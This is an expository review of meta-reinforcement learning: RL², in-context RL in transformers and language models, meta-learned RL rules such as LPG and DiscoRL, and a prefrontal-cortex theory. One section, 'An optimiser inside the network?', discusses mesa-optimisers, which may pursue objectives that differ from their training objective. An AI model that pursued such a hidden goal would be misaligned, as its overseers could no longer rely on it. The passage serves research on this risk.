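In RL², a single recurrent network learns each new task in its activity while its weights stay fixed, whereas a learned optimiser trains a separate optimisee. Two groups developed the idea at about the same time. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) takes its name from using reinforcement learning to train a reinforcement learner. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) calls its version deep meta-reinforcement learning. Both built on the recurrent learners of Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, which received the correct answer to each question one step later. An RL² network receives only the reward for its last action, so it also has to find out which actions are worth trying.

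### Training on whole trials

Each task is a decision problem $M$, such as a maze with a particular layout, drawn from a distribution $p(M)$. The agent gets several attempts, or episodes, at the same problem, and Duan and colleagues call the whole series a trial. At each step the network takes in the current observation $s_t$, its last action, the last reward and a flag $d$ that marks the end of an episode. It then updates its activity $h$ and picks an action:

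$$h_t = F_\phi(h_{t-1},\, s_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Within a trial, the activity carries over from one episode to the next, so the agent can use in its second attempt what it found in its first. RL² resets the activity between trials, so the agent starts the next problem with only the information stored in its weights $\phi$.

The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts $\phi$ to increase the total reward over all $N$ steps of a trial, with a discount $\gamma$ for later rewards:

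$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r_t\Big]$$

Because the sum covers the whole trial, an agent can earn more in total by giving up some early reward for information. Wang and colleagues tested this with a task in which the agent had five pulls on eleven levers, or "arms". One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh never gave more than 1, but the exact amount indicated which arm gave 5. An agent maximising only its next reward would choose one of the first ten arms, which give 1.4 on average, over the eleventh, which gives 0.55. But over five pulls, searching the ten arms one by one earns about 11 on average, while starting with the eleventh earns 20.55. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then stayed with the best one.

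### Learning with frozen weights

Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero after training and then tested the network on new problems, so any improvement during a trial could not have come from the outer loop changing the weights.

The clearest case is a task they adapted from Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys in the 1940s. The agent sees two unfamiliar images and has to turn towards one of them. One image always earns a reward and the other a penalty, and the two keep swapping sides at random. The first choice can only be a guess. From the second choice on, a well-trained network always picked the rewarded image, whether or not its guess had been right. The test images came from a set that it had never seen in training. With the weights frozen, the only thing that could have changed between the first choice and the second was the network's activity. (Not every network got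 that far. With the best settings, 43% of training runs reached top performance using two stacked LSTMs, and 26% using one.)

Two other results support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, the network performed at chance on every bandit task, even though the outer loop still used the reward to train the weights. They also cite a navigation experiment in which the goal moved to a new place at the start of each trial. A recurrent agent needed about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without recurrence, which received only the current image, didn't speed up.

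The network's choices can look much like the product of a textbook learning rule. In another experiment the arms' payoffs drifted, quickly in some trials and slowly in others. Wang and colleagues fitted the simple reward-prediction-error rule, $V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,\delta$, to the network's choices, with a separate learning rate $\alpha$ for each block of ten trials. The fitted rate was higher where payoffs changed faster, as it should be for a good learner. The fit improved further when they allowed for occasional random choices, which suggested to them that the network was not following exactly this rule. The equation was a useful description of the behaviour, but $\alpha$ did not measure how fast any connection was changing, because the connections were fixed.

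### Against hand-designed algorithms

Duan and colleagues tested the learned procedure on bandit problems. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, and 0 otherwise. They drew these probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent has to balance trying arms it knows little about against pulling the one that looks best.

Statisticians have worked on this problem for almost a century. Thompson sampling draws a random guess at each arm's payoff from the current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest guess. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff, and the bonus shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more often. The Gittins index scores each arm by its expected payoff plus the value of learning more about it. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal if the run never ends and later rewards count for less. The table shows the average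 total reward over 1,000 problems.

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Gittins | Thompson | UCB | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

On short runs, RL² did as well as the best hand-designed method or slightly better. It could beat the Gittins index because the index assumes an endless run, and *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) explains that a network trained on short runs can stop exploring sooner. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL²'s gain over random play was only 88% of the Gittins index's. Wang and colleagues' network, tested with two arms and 100 pulls, beat Thompson sampling and UCB but not the Gittins index.

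To find out why RL² fell behind on the hardest problem, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it then performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better algorithm, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

The same pattern appeared in decision problems with ten states and five actions, where an action affects the next state as well as the reward. Each episode lasted ten steps. With ten episodes, RL² earned 156.2, and the best of the six hand-designed methods earned 150.2. With 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7, and the best hand-designed method, an optimistic variant of Thompson sampling, earned 1,973.9. Training had taught the network to settle early on something that works, which makes sense when ten episodes give it only 100 steps to learn about 50 combinations of state and action.

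In the last test, the agent had to use camera images to find a target in a random maze, with two episodes in each maze and the target in the same place. On mazes it had not trained on, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In larger mazes than it had trained on, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. But the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Over five episodes in the small mazes, its routes grew slightly longer after the second, to 43.9 steps. Results also varied greatly with the network's initial weights, and these figures come from the best run.

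### A learner that expects its training tasks

Wang and colleagues' easiest bandit shows what a network can gain from its task distribution. There are two arms. One pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and which is which changes at random between trials. Suppose 1,000 trials begin with a pull of the left arm. In 500 of them the left arm is the good one, and it pays in 450. In the other 500 it pays in 50. Among the trials that begin with a reward, the left arm is therefore the good one in 450 out of 500, or 90%. The expected payoffs after that reward are

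$$\text{left: } 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82, \qquad \text{right: } 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

A learner that assumes the two probabilities are independent and uniform would draw a much weaker conclusion. It would expect 0.67 from the left arm and 0.5 from the right arm, which it hasn't tried. It would also estimate a one in three chance that the right arm is better, when the true chance is one in ten.

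The better-informed learner needs very little memory. Let $k$ be the number of results in favour of the left arm (rewards on the left and failures on the right) minus the number against it. The probability that the left arm is the good one is then

$$P(\text{left is good}) = \frac{9^k}{9^k + 1}$$

A network trained on this task can do as well as possible by tracking $k$ in its activity and pulling the left arm whenever $k$ is positive. Its weights would then contain the assumption that one arm's success is evidence against the other. This assumption is wrong for independent arms, and Wang and colleagues found that training on linked arms hurt performance on independent ones. On linked arms, networks trained on linked arms did about as well as the Gittins index and better than networks trained on independent arms. Networks trained on payoffs of 0.75 and 0.25 also did well on the harder case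 of 0.6 and 0.4.

The same sort of counting could explain a more surprising result. In the "two-step task", which neuroscientists use to look for planning, each of two actions usually leads to its own second state but sometimes to the other action's. One of these states gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. If an unusual transition ends in a reward, a learner that repeats rewarded actions will repeat the last one, while a planner will switch to the action that usually leads to the rewarding state. The trained network switched, although the algorithm that trained it does no planning. But the only thing that changes between trials is which state gives more rewards, so keeping count of the evidence for each state is enough to produce this behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network had a suitable representation of the task and did not plan.

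Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, turned this reasoning into a general theory. Start with a network that only has to predict the next observation $x_t$. For each training sequence, the outer loop picks a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$ and generates data from it without telling the network which task it picked. Among all the sequences that begin with the same data, the tasks occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. The predictions with the lowest average loss are therefore

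$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\; P(x_t \mid \theta,\, x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything observed so far. This is the average of the tasks' predictions, each weighted by its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data. Nobody has to compute the posterior. A network that fits the training sequences well enough will behave as if it had done so, and its activity has to keep whatever information about the past the prediction needs. For an agent that seeks reward, the corresponding ideal is the Bayes-optimal policy, which takes into account how much each action will reveal about the task. That is harder to learn, because the agent's own choices determine what data it gets.

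### How Bayesian are the trained networks?

The theory describes the best possible network. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states that the result holds if the model is expressive enough and the outer loop finds the global optimum. In Duan and colleagues' hardest bandit problem, the outer loop clearly had not found it.

The theory holds up well on small problems. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could compute the ideal solution. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the ideal, and separate training runs converged on it.

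They also compared the internal states. If a network and an ideal learner do the same computation, each one's state should be translatable into the other's without changing the outputs. Translating from the network to the ideal learner worked very well, but the opposite direction sometimes failed. They attribute this to the networks storing more information than the task required. The ideal learner is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, since both contain two heads and one tail, but an LSTM may be in a different state after each. This extra information also makes it risky to conclude too much from finding a posterior in a network's activity. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks' states could be translated fairly accurately, probably because a large random network retains information about almost all of its input.

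RL² can also fail to learn the optimal policy on harder tasks. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) describes a bandit task where this happened. A version with added modules trained to make predictions did learn the optimal policy, and its internal states were closer to the Bayes-optimal beliefs.

The strictest tests so far used transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A decision-pretrained transformer is trained on labelled examples to predict the best action in an unfamiliar task from a record of actions and rewards. In theory, with unlimited data and a large enough model, it should act exactly like Thompson sampling. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two properties that any such sampler must have. First, the order of past rewards shouldn't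 matter when the arms' payoffs are fixed. Second, the learner's present probability of choosing an arm must equal the average of its future probabilities over the futures it predicts, because a Bayesian learner can't expect its beliefs to shift in a particular direction. The transformers failed every test of the first property. Variants that could also predict rewards, which the second test requires, failed it in all but two settings. An architecture that ignores order did not solve the problem, because its action probabilities still shifted when Chen and colleagues changed individual rewards without changing any arm's average.

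Some of these transformers nevertheless performed almost as well as Thompson sampling. With 5,000 samples, each test can detect even a small discrepancy, so the failures show that the models are not exact posterior samplers, but they could still be close. They also weren't RL² networks, which are trained on a different objective. Still, the results give reason not to infer a learner's internal rule from its score.

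### An optimiser inside the network?

Some alignment researchers worry that a network containing a learning algorithm may also contain a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, calls the training algorithm the base optimiser. A trained network is a mesa-optimiser if it itself searches for options that score well on some objective. That objective could differ from the one used in training, and the problem of making them match is called inner alignment. RL² has two levels of learning, but it isn't a clear instance of a mesa-optimiser, because learning doesn't require search. The ideal learner for the two-armed example only tracks $k$ and checks its sign. It doesn't compare plans and contains no explicit objective. The frozen-weights test can't distinguish such a learner from one that searches. A network that found routes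 through unfamiliar mazes by comparing them internally would be a much better candidate, but Duan and colleagues did not look for this in their maze agent. Even without search, a network could learn to pursue something that was only correlated with reward in its training tasks. Ortega and colleagues add that learning algorithms can emerge in a network without anyone intending it, even when all the data come from a single source, and that it is hard to control what such a network learns to do.

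### Wider tasks and longer memories

In 2016 each network learned one narrow family of tasks, and training it took a lot of data. For the bandits, Duan and colleagues used up to 1,000 outer updates with 250,000 samples each. The trained network then needed a few hundred pulls to learn a new bandit. Later researchers have mostly kept the principle and changed the tasks, the network or the outer loop.

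*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) used a wider range of tasks. Its Adaptive Agent trained in a vast collection of computer-generated 3D worlds and games, some of which required experimenting, using tools or dividing up work with other players. As in RL², the agent kept its memory when the environment reset between attempts.

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed the outer loop by training a transformer on the complete learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks. The transformer learned to predict each next action from the history so far. With its weights fixed, it improved on new tasks. It needed less data than the algorithm it had learned from, so even training on a learner's behaviour did not simply reproduce that learner's rule.

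Their term, in-context reinforcement learning, has become the usual name for the field, and it reflects a change in where the learning is stored. Duan and colleagues' network had to compress everything it had learned about a task into the activity of 256 units. A transformer can access the record of its actions and rewards, which grows until it fills the context window, the most input the model can handle. Researchers have trained such models on increasingly varied tasks. *Vintix II* (2026) used 209 training tasks from ten domains, including robotics, heating control and driving, and kept another 46 for testing.

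According to *Reward Is Enough* (2025), most work on in-context reinforcement learning had used small models trained from scratch, and language models were still worse than standard algorithms at bandit problems. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the RL² objective to a pretrained language model, Qwen3. The model played three episodes of the same game with the full transcript in its context, and the outer loop rewarded the number of episodes it won. It was trained on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack, and tested on two others, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter version won the third episode.

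| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Reinforcement learning on single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning on three episodes | 55% | 59% |

The gain on Mastermind must come largely from training across episodes. Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, so it was not an entirely new problem, but the model trained on single episodes had also practised Wordle and did worse at Mastermind than the original model. In the maze, most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. After a failed first episode, the original model reached 1.6 new places on average, compared with 4.1 for the model with single-episode training and 4.7 for the model with three-episode training.

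A larger version, with 14 billion parameters, matched OpenAI's much bigger GPT-5.2 on average over the two games, although Lin and colleagues picked its best checkpoint using results from those same games. They limited each trial to three episodes because the transcript had to fit into 32,768 tokens (word fragments). Larger context windows would allow longer trials, but the outer loop would then have to connect early actions with much later rewards, which was already difficult for RL² with 500 pulls. The model also loses whatever it learned about a game once the transcript is gone. To keep what it learns, an agent needs a rule that changes its weights, and meta-learning can train such a rule too.

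## Can meta-learning discover the reinforcement learning rule itself?

Meta-training an RL² network produces an agent that can only handle tasks with the kinds of observation and action it was built for. A discovered reinforcement learning rule can instead train new agents. Each starts with random weights, which the rule updates from experience, as a hand-designed rule would. The same rule could therefore train a small network in a grid world and a much larger one on a video game. But because each agent starts untrained, it may need millions of steps, far more than a trained RL² network needs for a new task of a familiar kind.

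### Learned Policy Gradient

Most hand-designed rules rely on a value function, the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. Early attempts to meta-learn a rule kept this function and learned only how to change the policy. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh and colleagues (2020) tried to learn both what the agent should predict and how to use the predictions.

In their method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent has two outputs for each state $s$. One is the policy $\pi$, and the other is a vector $y$ of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Nobody specifies what $y$ means. After every 20 steps, the rule, an LSTM with weights $\phi$, goes through those steps from last to first, so that its output for an early step can depend on later rewards. Its inputs at each step are the reward, the discount, a flag for the end of an episode, the probability the agent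 gave to the action it took, and the vectors $y$ for the current and next states. It returns a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\Big]$$

A positive $\hat\pi$ makes the action $a$ more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the agent simply stores a score for each of two actions, and they are equally likely. With a step size of 0.1, a $\hat\pi$ of 1 raises the probability of the chosen action from 0.5 to 0.525. The second term moves $y$ towards its target. ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\alpha_y$ sets how much this term counts.)

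Ordinary temporal-difference learning has much the same form. If $y$ encoded the value $V$, the target could encode $r + \gamma V(s')$, and $\hat\pi$ could be the reward prediction error. LPG can learn this rule or a different one. It never receives the observation or the identity of the action, so it works with any agent that has the two outputs.

The outer loop runs many agents in different environments and adjusts $\phi$ to increase the reward that each agent earns after its updates. RL² is instead trained to increase the total reward earned while the agent learns. Oh and colleagues computed the meta-gradient by backpropagating through a limited number of agent updates at a time.

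The prediction vector $y$ makes this hard. At first $y$ has no effect on behaviour, so improving its target doesn't help until the rule also learns to use $y$, and learning to use $y$ doesn't help until $y$ contains information. Oh and colleagues had to penalise overconfident predictions and large outputs, and to adjust the learning rate for each environment during meta-training. Leaving out any one of these measures tended to make training very unstable.

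LPG was meta-trained on 15 toy environments: five grid worlds with objects in fixed places, five grid worlds with objects in random places, and five chains of states in which the first action determines a reward at the end. On most of them LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-designed method that uses a value function. A variant that kept an ordinary value function and learned only the policy update did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C, so most of the gain came from learning what to predict.

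To find out what $y$ represented, Oh and colleagues fixed the policy in an unfamiliar grid world and let LPG update only the predictions. Some entries became large near rewarding objects and smaller further away, as values do. A small network could predict the true values from $y$ almost as accurately as from the output of temporal-difference learning. It could also recover the values for heavier discounting of later rewards, which a single value per state doesn't contain. So $y$ contained information about values, but the experiment doesn't show that LPG used it as a value function.

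They then used LPG to train agents on Atari games with no further meta-training, though they chose learning rates and similar settings by hand. The agents reached superhuman scores on 14 games. LPG did worse than A2C overall but better on a few games. The number of superhuman scores grew with the number of toy environments used in meta-training, and the chains with delayed rewards helped especially. If that trend continued, a much larger set of environments might produce a competitive rule.

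### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this with DiscoRL. Their rule is a neural network, which they call the meta-network. It takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and sets targets for both the policy and the predictions. LPG's $\hat\pi$ only pushes the chosen action up or down, while DiscoRL's policy target gives a desired probability for every action. In outline, the agent changes its weights to reduce

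$$L(\theta) = D\big(\hat\pi,\, \pi_\theta(s)\big) + D\big(\hat y,\, y_\theta(s)\big)$$

where $\hat\pi$ now stands for those desired probabilities and $D$ measures the mismatch. As in LPG, some of the predictions have no preset meaning.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first rule is useless. Discovery then repeats the following steps:

1. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns with the current meta-network.
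2. New experience shows how well the updated agents perform.
3. The outer loop backpropagates through the agents' updates and adjusts the meta-network with the resulting meta-gradient.
4. When an agent reaches the end of its lifetime, a fresh one takes its place, so the rule has to work for beginners as well as for experienced agents.

Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN*, a later small-scale attempt to repeat the procedure, that lifetimes ranged from 20 million to 200 million steps. Gaspard also reports that the larger of DeepMind's two rules used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, and that the smaller one reached its best form after about 600 million steps on each training game, or 34 billion in total.

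Oh and colleagues discovered the smaller rule, Disco57, on the 57 standard Atari games. They then tested it on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks, neither of which was used in its discovery. They added both benchmarks to the training set for the larger rule, Disco103, so only Disco57's results on them measure transfer. Both rules also trained agents on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used in discovery.

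As with LPG, more training environments gave a better rule. Performance also rose with the variety and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. These gains came from the rule itself rather than from training an agent for longer, because the agents in the final tests all started from scratch.

The discovered predictions tracked events a moderate time ahead. Some anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated the future entropy of the policy, meaning how undecided the agent would be between its actions. An ordinary value function contains no information about this, so meta-learning found something that human designers had not built in. But people still chose the overall form of the rule, in which a network sets targets and gradient descent moves the agent towards them, and the search could not change that form.

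### Small agents and random games

DiscoRL's own Atari tests used large convolutional networks and 200 million steps per agent. Gaspard tried Disco103 with small fully connected networks and 4 million steps. For the Atari games, these agents received the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of images. Gaspard compared them with DQN, an older hand-designed method that learns the value of each action. The table shows mean scores over five agents.

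| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better on four of the six. This doesn't contradict the DeepMind results, since almost everything about the agents was different, but somebody with a small problem and a small budget can't assume that Disco103 will beat a much older method.

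Gaspard mainly asked whether humans need to design the training games. He replaced the human-designed games with 16 made of random neural networks. One network determined how each action changed a state of 32 numbers. Half the reward depended on agreeing with a randomly generated strategy, and half on a random score for the next state. He kept only games on which a variant of DQN learned to beat simple patterns of action. After 225 million steps of meta-training, less than 1% of Disco57's total, the new rule trained agents better than its random starting point did on all 26 evaluation games. On four random games held back from discovery, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. It did worse than DQN on all six tasks in the table and beat Disco103 only on Breakout.

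The random games give a reward at every step and always end after 128 steps, so they may offer little of the practice with delayed rewards that helped LPG so much. The budget was also very small, and one discovery run is not enough to tell which limitation mattered more.

### Other ways to search

Meta-gradients are unstable over long runs, and they need a rule that can be differentiated. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several other ways of finding a rule. They applied them to four learned components:

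- LPG, which replaces the whole update.
- LPO, which replaces one part of PPO. PPO is a widely used hand-designed method, and this part penalises large changes to the policy.
- OPEN, a learned optimiser made for reinforcement learning.
- A plainer optimiser, which receives only the parameter, its gradient and running averages of the gradient.

OPEN takes 20 inputs and is designed to address three difficulties in reinforcement learning. An agent's data change as its behaviour changes, so OPEN's inputs include how far training has progressed and how long the current batch has been in use. Agents can lose the ability to learn, so the inputs also include the depth in the network of the parameter being updated and a measure of whether the neuron that parameter feeds has gone dormant. Agents can also stop exploring too early, so OPEN makes its updates slightly random.

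Goldie and colleagues first trained each component as a neural network, using meta-gradients for LPG and evolution strategies for the others, except that for one version of OPEN they took an existing network. They then tried distillation, in which a second network learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on artificial inputs. The second network was either the same size or had layers half as wide. They also tried symbolic distillation, which uses evolution to search for a formula that reproduces those outputs. Finally, they used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to write rules as code. They gave it a hand-designed rule to start from, then the results of each attempt, and it proposed the next one.

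Meta-training used either a simulated four-legged robot or four simplified Atari games, and grid worlds for LPG. The tests included other robots and games.

| Method | New experience needed | Can people read the result? | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a network directly | A lot | Hardly | The only method that made good use of all OPEN's inputs |
| Distilling into a network of the same size | None | Hardly | Often a small gain on new tasks, but failed for recurrent OPEN |
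| Distilling into a smaller network | None | Hardly | Larger losses when it failed |
| Distilling into a formula | None | Partly | Failed with more than a few inputs |
| Proposals by a language model | Little | Yes | Good on new tasks with few inputs and a good starting rule |

The language model's replacements for LPO did worst on the training tasks and best on new ones. This is not surprising, because they closely resembled PPO, which people had designed to work widely. The language model also wrote by far the best version of the plain optimiser. It failed badly with the simpler, non-recurrent form of OPEN, and many of its proposals didn't run. When it started from Adam instead of gradient descent, its best optimiser beat the recurrent OPEN network on new tasks, but that optimiser was almost identical to Adam and had the benefit of a learning rate tuned separately for each environment.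 Goldie and colleagues could not try the method on LPG, because there was no hand-designed rule with a prediction vector like LPG's to start from.

They recommend asking a language model when the inputs are few and easy to understand, a good starting rule exists, and the user can tune settings on the new task. For rules with many inputs, they recommend training a network directly, then trying distillation at the same size if the rule has no memory or a short one. They advise against symbolic distillation in most cases. They found each rule only once and did not tune the searches, so small differences mean little. Their advice on language models is also based on o3-mini, a model from early 2025. Current models are far stronger and might handle 20 inputs, so that advice may no longer hold.

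### Rules written by language models

In Goldie and colleagues' searches, the language model mostly stayed close to its starting rule. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to prevent this in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. They barred their language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, from using three standard ingredients: temporal-difference errors, targets based on the agent's own value estimates, and the usual pairing of a policy with a learned value function.

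The search kept several separate populations of rules, written as programs. To produce a new rule, the language model either rewrote one component of an existing rule or combined two rules, with a preference for pairs that scored well but had different code. Each new rule then trained agents from scratch on five control tasks, five times per task. Each search ran for ten generations, and one generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs.

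GPT-5.2 produced the two best rules, and both learn a model of the environment. One uses the model to plan a few steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate the plans. The other simulates short sequences of steps in the model and differentiates through them to improve the policy directly. Sygkounas and colleagues compared these rules with four standard methods on ten tasks, using the best checkpoint from each run. At least one of the new rules scored highest on three tasks and tied for the highest score on two more. A standard method won on the other five, sometimes by a wide margin. On a two-legged walking task, the better new rule scored 1,604, compared with 3,163 for PPO and 4,595 for SAC, a standard method for continuous control.

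Five of the ten tasks were not used in the evolution, and on those the new rules won once, tied once and lost three times. Even these were not completely fresh tests, because Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the rules' constants after the evolution and reported the best results on each task. Choosing the best checkpoint also hides the fact that the agents often got worse again later in training.

In one experiment, adding a banned ingredient, a learned value function, to the first rule's planner lowered its best scores on all three tasks tried but made results more consistent between runs. The rule found under the ban therefore wasn't simply missing a value function. Sygkounas and colleagues nevertheless describe their rules as new combinations of known mechanisms, not fundamentally new forms of update.

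Ordinary tuning can also produce good scores on the tasks used in a search. *DiscoGen* (2026) has language models write a reinforcement learning algorithm, then tests it on hidden games as well as the ones they practised on. One prompt from its automatic prompt search puts a better network width first and a better exploration setting second. Such changes may well help on the hidden games, but they don't change the learning rule.

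### Learning beside a partner who is also learning

DiscoRL's training environments did not change in response to the agent's learning, whereas a partner who is also learning does change. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, in this situation. In the first test, on three simple games with eight runs each, Disco103 earned less than MAPPO in all 24 comparisons.

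Later experiments used more demanding cooperative tasks. In wind flocking, one agent can shelter the other from the wind. In navigation, both agents must be at their goals at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by delivering soup. Each result in the table is an average over 12 runs, and the scores before training are calculated from the reported changes.

| Test | Disco103 | MAPPO |
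|---|---|---|
| Wind flocking, partner learns from shared experience | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Wind flocking, partner learns from separate experience | −0.44 | 0.45 |
| Navigation, score after a million steps | 1.83 | 1.74 |
| Navigation, task completed with own partner | 68% | 95% |
| Navigation, task completed with unfamiliar partners | 46% | 95% |
| Overcooked, score with own partner | 2.8 | 18.5 |
| Overcooked, score with unfamiliar partners | 10.0 | 3.0 |
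| Overcooked, same test before training | 13.3 | 12.8 |

In wind flocking, Disco103 depended heavily on a partner that learned from their shared experience. When the partner learned in a separate copy of the world, the team's average score over training fell by 0.75, while MAPPO's hardly changed. The gap grew steadily as Luo and Li strengthened the sheltering effect, but it was already 0.47 with the effect switched off, so the physical link between the agents can explain only part of it. OPEN, running inside the same PPO system as MAPPO, was also somewhat sensitive to where the partner's experience came from, but much less than Disco103.

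The navigation results show that a team's score can be misleading. After 131,000 steps, the Disco103 team's score had improved by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with an untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before any training. The improvement came from the partner, or from habits that worked only for that pair. After a million steps, Disco103 scored slightly higher than MAPPO, although one of the two statistical tests left this in doubt. It still completed the task much less often, which is possible because the score rewards getting close to the goals even if the team doesn't finish.

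Luo and Li emphasise the Overcooked result with unfamiliar partners, where Disco103 scored more than three times as high as MAPPO. They attribute this to Disco103's flexibility, since MAPPO's agents had learned rigid routines and kept getting in their partners' way. The scores before training suggest a less favourable explanation. Training made both agents worse with unfamiliar partners, and Disco103, which had learned very little about making soup, got worse by less. About 95% of its score came from the two of the ten partners that followed a fixed script and could cook competently by themselves, so an agent could score well with them largely by staying out of the way.

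The comparison covers whole learning systems, including how they store and reuse experience, so the rule itself may not explain every difference. Poor settings are an unlikely explanation, at least for wind flocking and navigation, because trying nine combinations of learning rate and exploration barely helped Disco103. Luo and Li also continued Disco103's meta-training with a learning partner present. In a short experiment, matching the partner's source of experience to the later test made no reliable difference. In a longer one, they produced 48 new rules and measured how far their weights had moved from Disco103's, but did not report how well fresh agents learn with these rules.

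## Does the prefrontal cortex learn the way these networks do?

In 2018 a group at DeepMind proposed that the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, works like RL². In their theory, slow changes in its synapses produce a network that can then learn quickly through its activity alone.

### Two systems that learn from reward

The theory grew out of a puzzle about dopamine, a chemical released by cells deep in the brain. On the standard account, brief rises and falls in dopamine signal a reward prediction error. This signal strengthens or weakens synapses in the striatum, a region below the cortex that helps to select actions, so actions that turned out well become more likely. In the earlier notation, dopamine is $\delta$, and the synapses store what the animal has learned.

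The prefrontal cortex also seems to learn from reward. Some of its neurons represent how much reward an animal can expect from an action or an object. Others represent the animal's recent choices and what they earned. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind argue that these signals together amount to a complete reinforcement learning algorithm that runs in neural activity rather than through changes in synapses.

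An earlier theory held that dopamine trains habits by strengthening whatever action led to reward (model-free learning), while the prefrontal cortex plans with an internal model of the task (model-based learning). But experiments kept finding dopamine signals that reflected the structure of a task, which a pure habit system would not represent.

### Three premises and one derived rule

Wang and Kurth-Nelson took three premises from earlier research:

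- The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the parts of the striatum and thalamus that it connects to. The network receives perceptions along with the last action and reward, and it outputs an action and an estimate of value.
- Dopamine carries a reward prediction error that slowly adjusts the synapses of this network by model-free learning.
- The animal faces a series of related tasks instead of a single task.

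RL² works under these same conditions. If all three hold, dopamine should gradually turn the prefrontal network into a second learner, suited to the tasks the animal usually faces.

In the computer model, an LSTM with 48 units usually stands for the whole prefrontal network. Apart from a term that encourages exploration, its weights $\phi$ change according to

$$\Delta\phi \propto \delta_t\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t) + \beta_v\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\phi V_\phi(h_t), \qquad \delta_t = R_t - V_\phi(h_t)$$

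Here $h_t$ is the network's activity, $R_t$ is the discounted reward that follows, and $\beta_v$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and the second improves the value estimate.

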